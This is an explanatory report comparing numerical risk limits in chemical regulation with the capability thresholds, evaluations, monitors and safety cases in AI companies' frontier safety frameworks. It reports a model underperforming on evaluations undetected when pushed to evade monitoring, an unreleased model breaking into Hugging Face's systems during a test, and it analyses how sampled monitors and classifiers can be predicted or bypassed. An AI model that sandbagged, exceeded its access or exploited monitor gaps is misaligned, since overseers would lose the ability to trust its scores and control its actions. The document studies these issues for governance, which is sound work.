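The calculation behind these figures starts with a chemical's unit risk, which is the lifetime cancer risk from breathing one microgram per cubic metre of air. EPA's current range for benzene is roughly 2 to 8 in 1 million. With a value of 5 in 1 million, someone who breathed 40 micrograms per cubic metre for 70 years would have an added risk of:

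40 × 5 in 1,000,000 = 2 in 10,000

To get the expected number of cases per year, analysts multiply the number of people by their average lifetime risk and divide by 70, the assumed lifetime in years. EPA published the number of people and cases in each risk band for the coke plants after the new controls, which is enough to calculate the average risk.

| Lifetime risk | People | Average risk | Cases per year |
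|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 2.3 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 70 million | 4 in 100 million | 0.04 |

About 80 percent of the expected cases are among people whose individual risk is below 1 in 1 million. A limit on individual risk protects people living next to the plant, but does little to limit the total number of cases if a pollutant reaches millions of people. EPA therefore considers both individual risk and the total number of cases.

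Congress wrote a numerical risk threshold into the Clean Air Act in 1990. According to EPA, the agency first sets standards based on technology and then reviews the risk that remains. It must set further standards if the most exposed person still faces a cancer risk of 1 in 1 million or more. This trigger threshold works only if someone assesses the risk. In March 2026, EPA proposed to reconsider its 2024 standards for plants that sterilize products with ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas. The Environmental Protection Network objects in *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026) that the proposal discards the 2024 finding of high risks and would let emissions rise without estimating the effect on health. In a separate rule for makers of polyether polyols, EPA set ethylene oxide standards through a technology review and dropped a proposed second review of residual risk.

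### Unreasonable risk in chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 lets EPA restrict chemicals that present an "unreasonable risk". EPA originally applied this threshold by weighing a chemical's harm to health against its benefits and the cost of controlling it.

In 1989, EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban most products containing asbestos. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban. By EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would have cost $128 million to $227 million and saved about three lives over 13 years, or $43 million to $76 million per life. The judges thought that cost unreasonable, and also faulted EPA for not showing that milder restrictions would fail. EPA hardly used this power again for the next 25 years.

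Since Congress amended the act in 2016, EPA has had to decide whether a risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or non-risk factors", as EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) puts it. The agency considers cost later, when it chooses what restrictions to impose. Congress kept the term "unreasonable risk" but changed it from a threshold that balanced risk against cost to something closer to a ceiling on risk.

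For cancer, EPA usually compares the estimated lifetime risk with a benchmark. The benchmark is 1 in 10,000 for workers, and between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000 for consumers and the public. A risk above the benchmark is not automatically unreasonable.

For most other harms, EPA uses a margin of exposure:

margin of exposure = dose associated with harm ÷ dose people receive

Assessors calculate a margin by dividing the level of exposure associated with harm by the level people receive, and a small margin is a cause for concern. They commonly require a margin of at least 10 to allow for differences between people, or 100 if the evidence comes from animals. In 2024 a federal judge used this method to assess fluoride in drinking water. One estimate associated 4 milligrams per litre with lower IQ in children, and the recommended level in US water is 0.7, which gives a margin of about 5.7.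 The judge found an unreasonable risk and ordered EPA to act. An appeals court vacated the order in May 2026 without deciding whether the risk was unreasonable, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*.

The result often depends on assumptions about how people use a chemical. Suppose a solvent gives unprotected workers a 1-in-2,000 lifetime risk of cancer, and a respirator cuts their exposure tenfold. The risk is five times the benchmark if EPA ignores respirators and half the benchmark if it assumes every worker wears one. EPA's 2024 procedures prohibit assuming that every worker does. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene*, a law firm's commentary, explains that a 2025 proposal would let the agency consider information about protective equipment.

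Under the 2024 procedures, EPA makes one finding for a chemical as a whole. The same proposal would return to a separate finding for each use, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. EPA could also leave some uses and exposures out of an evaluation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). Neither change would alter the 1-in-10,000 benchmark, but each could affect which chemicals the agency restricts.

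Courts also examine the evidence behind the numbers. In 2020 EPA found that methylene chloride, a solvent used in degreasing and paint removal, posed an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of its 53 uses (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). A 2024 rule banned 40 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated both the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk. The judges found EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence (Bergeson, 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). They also held that the agency may not dismiss contrary information without a strong justification.

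### Risk limits for AI

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way to connect such limits to AI safety frameworks. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a model contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. To apply this limit, a company would map how a model's abilities could lead to the attack, estimate the level of ability at which the risk would reach the limit, and adopt that level as its capability threshold.

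For example, analysts might conclude that the risk would reach the limit if a model raised novices' success rate at a certain laboratory task from 5 percent to 20 percent. The company would then test for that improvement at each release, without having to re-estimate the probability of an attack.

Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. They thought the risk limit was still useful for justifying where companies set those thresholds. They also argued that regulators, not companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

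*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee et al., 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests numerical limits taken from a survey of those that governments and industries set for accidents with many victims. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, the highest tolerable frequency in that survey ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. These two figures differ by a factor of a million, as do the Supreme Court's two examples in the benzene case.

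The report tentatively advised Anthropic to set a limit in that range for the strictest safety level in its policy at the time, and a limit 100 times lower for the level below. These limits are trigger thresholds, which a company would compare with the risk a model would pose without safeguards. A model that exceeded one would need stronger safeguards, but the company could still release it.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues mainly criticized relative limits. Anthropic had tentatively planned to apply its strictest level once the risk of misuse with AI in some field equalled the risk without it. They cited an estimate that the risk of a biological catastrophe without AI is about 1 in 100 per year. A model could therefore have added 100 times the risk allowed by the most lenient limit in the survey before the strictest level applied. Estimates of this baseline risk also vary, and a company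 could choose the one that suited it.

### Converting a limit into deaths

The most lenient of these limits is a 1-in-10,000 annual probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If such an event killed exactly 1,000, the expected toll would be:

1 in 10,000 × 1,000 deaths = 0.1 deaths per year

Over 70 years, the chance of at least one such event would be about 0.7 percent. But the limit allows the same probability for larger events. If the event killed 1 million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. A company that wanted to prevent this would need to set a lower probability limit for larger disasters, as many industries do.

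The AI limit is also the same number as EPA's 1 in 10,000 for benzene, but EPA's figure is one person's risk over a lifetime, while the AI figure is the annual risk of an event somewhere in the world. With 8 billion people alive, a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of 1,000 deaths gives the average person a lifetime risk of dying this way of about 1 in 1.1 billion, which is close to the Supreme Court's example of a risk that is clearly not significant. Limits on individual risk therefore do little to restrain rare disasters, and regulators who worry about such disasters set separate limits for them.

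Another problem is deciding whether the limit applies to each developer or to all developers combined. If ten developers each release a model with a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 per year, and the risks are independent, each developer complies but the total risk to the public is about 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the limit.

### Quantitative risk models

Researchers have begun to estimate the risks these limits would cover. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If models did match the virologists, but with safeguards on the models and mandatory screening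 of DNA orders in place, the estimate was 0.4 percent. Most participants did not expect models to match the virologists before 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 already had.

Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI built a simple model of attacks by individuals in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He estimated that if AI could help 10 percent of people with a science degree make a virus as complex as influenza, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. This would add an expected 12,000 deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. He described these estimates as highly uncertain.

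The increases in these two studies, 1.2 and 0.85 percentage points, are 120 and 85 times the 1-in-10,000 limit. Even with the safeguards, the experts' estimate was 0.1 points above their baseline, or ten times the limit. The comparison is rough because both studies consider AI in general rather than one company's model. Still, a company that accepted the estimates could not easily argue that the risk was small by the standards of other industries.

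These estimates depend on inputs that nobody can measure well. Suppose analysts believe that five groups a year will try to use a model to make a biological weapon. Each has a 1-in-100 chance of having the necessary laboratory and materials. For a group that does, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model's advice makes the difference between failure and an attack that kills 1,000 people. The annual probability is:

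5 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20,000

This is half the 1-in-10,000 limit. The result changes if another expert disagrees tenfold about the last input.

| Chance that the advice makes the difference | Annual probability | Expected deaths per year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.005 | One-twentieth |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 | Half |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | Five times |

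Modellers can also give every input a range and have a computer sample thousands of combinations. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, used this technique in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The paper's nine risk models break cyberattacks into steps, and human and simulated experts use an AI model's test scores to estimate how the AI model would affect each step.

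In the biological example, suppose the analysts are 90 percent confident that each of the three inputs is within a factor of ten of their estimate, and that their errors are independent. The 90 percent range for the result is then about 1 in 1.1 million to 1 in 370. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is still 1 in 20,000, but the mean is about 1 in 1,100, because the high values raise the mean much more than the low values reduce it. The model is within the limit if the company uses the median, but at about nine times the limit if it uses the mean. If a company publishes a numerical limit without specifying which figure it will use, its later choice can determine whether the model passes. EPA avoided this problem for benzene by using a deliberately high estimate of individual risk.

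### Whether the numbers improve decisions

Like written weights, a numerical limit makes disagreements easier to find. Two experts who fill in the calculation above may discover that they disagree only about how much the model's advice would help a group that already has a laboratory. Researchers could then study that question.

Numerical limits can also force an agency to do work it would otherwise skip. OSHA estimated the risk from benzene only after the Supreme Court required it to. EPA had to explain in writing why it accepted a risk of 6 in 10,000, a departure from its limit that nobody would have noticed under a purely verbal standard.

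The argument against numbers is that they can make a choice look like a measurement. A reader who saw only "1 ppm" would not guess that it came from the sensitivity of old instruments. An AI company that wants to release a model can put the probability of the last step at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and outsiders would have no data to refute it. Chemical regulators have studies of exposed workers and animals, yet EPA's finding on methylene chloride failed in court.

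This objection is strongest when the estimate is close to the limit. In the biological example, the limit lies well inside the range of uncertainty, so the calculation cannot settle whether the model passes. It would settle the question if the whole range fell on one side of the limit. A company can reduce the scope for manipulation by deciding what the limit is, and whether it applies to the median or the mean, before anyone estimates the risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe this order in conventional risk management, where criteria for acceptable risk are set at the planning stage.

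Companies can also check some of the inputs to a risk estimate after release. In its benzene decision, the Supreme Court similarly noted that OSHA could require medical tests for workers exposed to less than the legal limit and lower the limit if they fell ill. An AI company cannot wait for a catastrophe to test its estimate of 1 in 20,000. But if it assumed that five groups a year would try to make a biological weapon and its monitoring detects 20 in the first three months, it knows that the estimate was too low.

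## Using model capabilities as triggers in AI safety frameworks

Experts who estimate the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism can easily disagree tenfold about how much a model's advice would help an attacker. AI companies mostly avoid having to settle such disagreements. They first ask whether a new model can do something specific, such as help a novice make a known pathogen. If it can, they add safeguards or do further review before considering whether the risk is acceptable.

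A company can test a model's capabilities before release using the model and a set of tasks, and can repeat the tests on its next model. To estimate the risk, it would also need information about attackers, defenders and rival products, which no test of the model can provide. Capability tests also save work when the results are negative. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the thresholds is considered an acceptable risk, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm.

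But capability is only one cause of risk. A model with 500 million users gives attackers more opportunities than an equally capable model with 1,000. Anthropic partly allows for this by setting "capability or usage" thresholds. One covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and a model reaches it only if people rely on it heavily and it has extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could push a model over that threshold by giving it more access, without making it more capable.

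### From threat model to safeguard

A capability threshold is one step in a process that starts with a threat model, a description of how an AI model could lead to a particular harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains an example involving zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a software's makers do not yet know about.

1. **Threat model.** Someone uses AI to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.
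2. **Capability threshold.** The model could "substantially contribute" to finding and exploiting flaws that would take human expert teams a month or more, at a much lower cost than anyone could manage without advanced AI.
3. **Evaluation.** Testers check whether the model can reliably find and exploit flaws in complex, real code. Meta has no fixed set of tests and typically begins testing for cyber risks once a model reaches a certain standard in coding.
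4. **Safeguard.** If the model reaches the threshold, Meta restricts access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It deploys the model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to a lower level.

Each link can fail separately. Testers might measure the right ability but miss an attack that nobody put in the threat model. Meta limits its framework to outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. A harm that built up slowly and could be reversed would not trigger the framework's safeguards, however large it was, although Meta has other processes for such harms.

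Reaching a threshold often does not strictly determine which safeguards a company applies. Google recommends a level of security for each threshold, but may accept less if similar models from other companies have weaker security, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Meta restricts access to the weights of models at its highest threshold only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

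### The current thresholds compared

Google's framework dates from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026. Meta's is the second version of its policy. OpenAI's thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach, but states that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

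In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds to classify its model Astra that September.

The table paraphrases the main thresholds and puts the words that most need judgment in bold. Anthropic's cyberattack entry comes from its May 2025 policy, which listed cyber operations as a capability to keep assessing but set no threshold for them.

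| | Biological weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons: can **significantly** help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, weapons with **serious** potential for catastrophe. Novel weapons: can **functionally substitute** for scarce world-class experts | Can **significantly** enhance or automate **sophisticated** destructive attacks |
| OpenAI, High | Can give novices **meaningful** help in creating known threats | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating entire attacks on **reasonably hardened** targets |
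| OpenAI, Critical | Can enable an expert to develop a **highly dangerous** novel threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help | Can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in **many hardened** critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out **novel** attacks on **hardened** targets from a general goal |
| Google | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at **severe** scale | Gives **sufficient** help with **high-impact** attacks to add expected harm at **severe** scale |
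| Meta, High | Could **substantially contribute** to a threat scenario, such as small groups with little skill learning to carry out complex biological work | Could **substantially contribute** to a threat scenario, such as the zero-day example above |
| Meta, Critical | Could **uniquely enable** a threat scenario once deployed, with no way to mitigate the risk, or could **substantially contribute** to one during development | Same test |

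"Hardened" means protected by strong security measures. The biological thresholds also cover chemical weapons, and Google's covers radiological and nuclear weapons too.

The companies agree more about baselines than about the size of the effect. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines avoid the unnoticed build-up of risk that Ziosi and colleagues warned about, but they become harder to test against as people get used to working with AI.

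None of the companies' adjectives specifies how much help is too much. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task using the internet, and 16 of another 100 complete it using both the internet and the model. One evaluator could call this 60 percent increase significant. Another could point out that 84 people with the model still failed, and that the difference could easily have arisen by chance. They could still disagree if the threshold said "meaningfully" or "substantially" instead of "significantly".

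Under Meta's "uniquely enable" test, if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, each company could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it. Meta also describes its thresholds as assessments of risk before mitigation, but a deployed model counts as critical under this test only if nobody can mitigate the risk. Staff therefore have to judge the safeguards before they can classify the model.

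Google's thresholds are the closest to the risk limits they were meant to replace. Applying their "additional expected harm" criterion literally would require an estimate of how often attacks would succeed. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Examples can narrow a phrase without replacing it with a number. In footnotes to its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic explains that the "small number" of specialists a model might replace could mean hundreds, and that catastrophic harm means events at least comparable to COVID-19. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With these details, an evaluator can at least choose the right participants for a test.

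### A worked case: Astra and cyberattack

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the release, reports the classification. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, explained the main evidence.

OpenAI began with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Astra scored 100 percent, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because descriptions of the flaws might have been in its training data. The Critical threshold also concerns undiscovered flaws.

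OpenAI built a new version of the test to reduce the first problem. It uses 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the results alongside those of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 version | 39.0% | 11.5% |
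| ExploitGym, another test of developing exploits | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench, working out what a program does without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |

Astra did much better than Sol on the recent vulnerabilities, but 20 tasks is a small sample. If the tasks were a random selection of such flaws, the 95 percent range around Astra's score could be as wide as 18 to 60 percent. During the test, Astra also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an attack.

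OpenAI then had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded from its investigation as a whole that Astra met the Critical threshold.

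The expert tests are the strongest part of this case because they closely resemble what the threshold describes. However, the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes successful expert tests on only two. Generalizing from two systems to many seems reasonable for a model that also did well on the other tests, but it is still a judgment. OpenAI also does not specify how much the experts guided Astra, which matters because the threshold requires the model to work without human intervention.

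The announcement also doesn't include a score for human experts on the same tasks, or an alert level, meaning a score set in advance that would have prompted closer review. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI would still have rated Astra Critical with a score of 25 percent on the new ExploitBench. These omissions matter less here because OpenAI reached the more cautious conclusion. If it had decided that 39 percent was safely below the threshold, outsiders would have had no figure to use in challenging that decision.

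### Human baselines and alert levels

A human baseline gives a score a practical meaning. Suppose professional security researchers, given a week, solve 40 percent of the new ExploitBench tasks. A model that scores 39 percent is then about as good as a professional on those tasks, and a company could treat 40 percent as a rough sign that a model has reached the company's threshold.

The alert level has to be lower than the capability threshold, because models improve between assessments. Google sets "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment. The score of OpenAI's models rose by a factor of about 3.4 from Sol to Astra. If a company with a 40 percent threshold expected another jump of that size before its next assessment, it would need an alert level of about 11.8 percent (40 ÷ 3.4). Sol scored 11.5 percent, so it would have fallen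 just below the alert level, and its successor would have almost reached the threshold without any extra review.

Google may run tests more often or adjust its alert thresholds if faster progress makes the safety buffer too small. It may also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided the model remains far from the capability threshold and the risk is acceptable. This is sensible if the test is too easy, but a company under pressure to release could use the same reasoning to dismiss an inconvenient result. Publishing the old level, the new level and the reason would make such misuse easier to detect.

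A low score is useful only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Testers call this elicitation, and METR lists full elicitation among the common elements of company safety policies. It can mean giving the model better tools or more computing time, or testing a version without safeguards. OpenAI reported Astra's results with the special access it grants for security work. That access is appropriate for measuring what the model can do, but the results show little about what an ordinary user could get from it.

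Even good elicitation may fail if the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Monitoring a model's written reasoning therefore cannot by itself establish that a low score reflects the model's true ability, though the result does not show that Astra underperformed unprompted.

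Easy tests can rule out a dangerous ability but not confirm one. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing viruses probably cannot guide a novice through the work. But a perfect score does not show that a model can, because the novice might still contaminate every sample. Once models reach the top of such a test, as Astra did on the original ExploitBench, the test can no longer rule anything out, and the company needs harder and usually more expensive evidence.

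### Prespecified tests and affirmative cases

A company can respond to these problems by choosing tests and pass marks in advance and following the results, or by making an affirmative case, an argument from all the available evidence that the model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic replaced fixed tests with affirmative cases in October 2024.

The May 2025 version of the policy shows how an affirmative case works in practice. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have a full assessment. A model met this test if it had at least four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Six months' worth of accumulated improvements to training and testing methods also triggered a full assessment.

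In the full assessment, staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after outsiders improved it, barring surprising advances in widely available methods. If they could not, the company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

Requiring an affirmative case is effective in large part because missing evidence counts against the company. Suppose a model does well on written questions about making a pathogen, but the company has not tested whether novices can follow its advice in a laboratory. Under a policy with one prespecified laboratory test, somebody would have to decide what a missing result means. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to run the test, find another convincing argument or apply stronger safeguards.

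The main objection is that the company then fixes almost nothing in advance. It chooses the tests, interprets the scores and decides whether its own argument is convincing. A team that wants to release a model can keep looking until it finds a reason to discount a high score. If the company had set a pass mark beforehand, outsiders could at least see that it had changed its mind.

This objection is somewhat too strong for the 2025 policy, which specified when a full assessment was due and what happened if it was inconclusive. The objection applies better to the current policy. Anthropic now says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument instead, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

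The 2026 rewrite also weakened the consequences of a failed argument. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the rewrite, predicts that the move away from "hard commitments" will upset some people. But it points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments.

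OpenAI has faced related criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the 2025 version with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that its safeguards sections do not specify a level of assurance. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

A company could combine the two approaches by using prespecified tests only to trigger more caution. For example, it might announce that any model scoring above 12 percent on a certain test will get stronger safeguards, while reserving the right to add safeguards for lower-scoring models if other evidence is worrying. Evaluators could still respond to new risks, but they could not dismiss a high score. The company would sometimes apply safeguards it did not need, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for abandoning fixed tests. Whether this is acceptable depends on how expensive or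 disruptive the safeguards are.

### Applying safeguards before the evidence is clear

Precautionary activation means applying a threshold's safeguards because the company cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer make a convincing case that the model was unable to significantly help novices with biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could.

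The safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from theft by non-state attackers. Although Anthropic adopted them as a precaution, its policy still required a further assessment to confirm that the model did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated it as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had begun preparing the month before, when it outlined stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

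The reasoning resembles that used earlier to choose a significance level for drug trials, where the best threshold depended on the harm from each kind of error. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $5 million, and missing safeguards would cause $100 million in expected harm once a model has crossed the capability threshold. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 5 ÷ 100, or 5 percent. A company that waited until the model was more likely than not to have crossed it would act far too late.

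A missed threshold can leave a capable model without the safeguards it needs. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring increases the computing power needed by roughly 20 percent, so applying it to every model would be expensive.

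With Astra, a separate model, OpenAI acted earlier. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of preliminary tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning in all autonomous tasks. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have left the model in use without these protections for more than three weeks.

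Companies have extended their precautions since 2025. The 2025 measures focused on misuse and theft, whereas OpenAI's response to Astra protected against harm during development, including harm from the model acting without a malicious user. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, whether or not anyone suspects that the model has reached the Critical threshold.

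Google has added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers models able to understand their situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. This definition includes the same uncertainty that led Anthropic and OpenAI to take precautions in 2025.

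For known biological weapons, Anthropic now commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. When a company already applies such safeguards to all its strongest models, little changes if it cannot rule out that a new model has reached the threshold. Evaluators must then focus on whether the safeguards work and whether the model has reached the next threshold.

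## Deciding whether the remaining risk justifies deployment

Once a model reaches a capability threshold, the company tests whether its safeguards would prevent the harms in the threat model. Staff then write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Finally, someone judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable by comparing it with a limit or with the benefits of deployment.

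Deployment includes use inside the company. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers Model 2, an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company does not plan to release. The public cannot misuse Model 2 without access to it, but thieves could steal it, and it could sabotage the research it helps with. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic now reviews such models before internal use. The review is much shorter than a full assessment and mostly consists of discussions among key staff.

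### Testing the safeguards

Safeguards against misuse come in layers. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers (models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards).

Testers attack these layers and count their successes. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, about 100 of 10,000 similar attempts by real attackers would succeed. The result also depends on who the testers are. According to Mowshowitz, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. A company that relied only on its own testers could easily overrate its classifiers.

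To guard against harm from the model itself, Anthropic monitors what its models do for staff. One monitor examines a random 25 percent of the potentially consequential actions that models take in common coding tools. If it recognized every harmful action it examined, it would have about a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of detecting at least one action in a plan that required ten, but only a 25 percent chance if the plan required one. Other monitors would catch some of these cases, but Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle predict which uses they do not cover.

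A safeguard can also pass every test and then not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological classifiers were missing from some contractors' traffic, which staff had marked as internal use, between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people took part in these exchanges. Anthropic's main worry was that the mistake pointed to similar gaps it had not yet found.

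Gaps in a classifier's coverage can matter more than its accuracy on the requests it covers. Suppose a classifier blocks 99 percent of the dangerous requests it screens, but 2 percent of all dangerous requests are never screened. Just under 3 percent then get through, about two-thirds of them because they were not screened. Halving the classifier's miss rate would reduce the risk less than screening the remaining 2 percent.

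### Making the safety case

Anthropic's August argument about misalignment is a safety case for models already in use. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside commentary, observes that Anthropic set out this threat more formally than the other two, automated research and chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic divides misalignment into known and unknown kinds. It then divides the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment, which would appear across many situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some. For each:

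risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic puts almost none of these quantities into numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) instead describes them in words, for example calling unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and safeguards "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from it.

Setting out the argument this way helps critics show which step they reject. Mowshowitz accepts that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely but rejects the claim about mitigation. If such misalignment existed undetected, Anthropic's detection methods would already have failed, so there would be less reason to trust them to stop the harm. This objection seems right, so the third factor in the formula has to be the share of harm that safeguards would miss if earlier checks had already missed the problem.

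He also doubts that Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe is complete enough. Ruling out those eight does little to rule out a ninth. Anthropic concedes that much of the case would fail if its models turned out to be good at acting covertly.

### When the residual risk is acceptable

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Models at the High level must have such safeguards before deployment, and models at the Critical level must also have them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not specify an acceptable probability of such harm. "Minimize" alone would call for every possible precaution, so the amount of precaution required depends on the meaning of "sufficiently", which OpenAI's leaders interpret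 case by case after an internal review.

Google requires a safety case for each threshold a model has reached. It makes the model generally available only after reviewers decide that the safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. "Acceptable" is no more precise than "sufficiently", but a written safety case gives reviewers a specific argument that they can reject.

The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to make more of the judgment in advance. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, a company must define measurable tiers for each major risk, based at least on model capabilities and including one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It then applies them with a safety margin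 to allow for later improvements to the model, weaknesses in the tests, and people getting around the safeguards.

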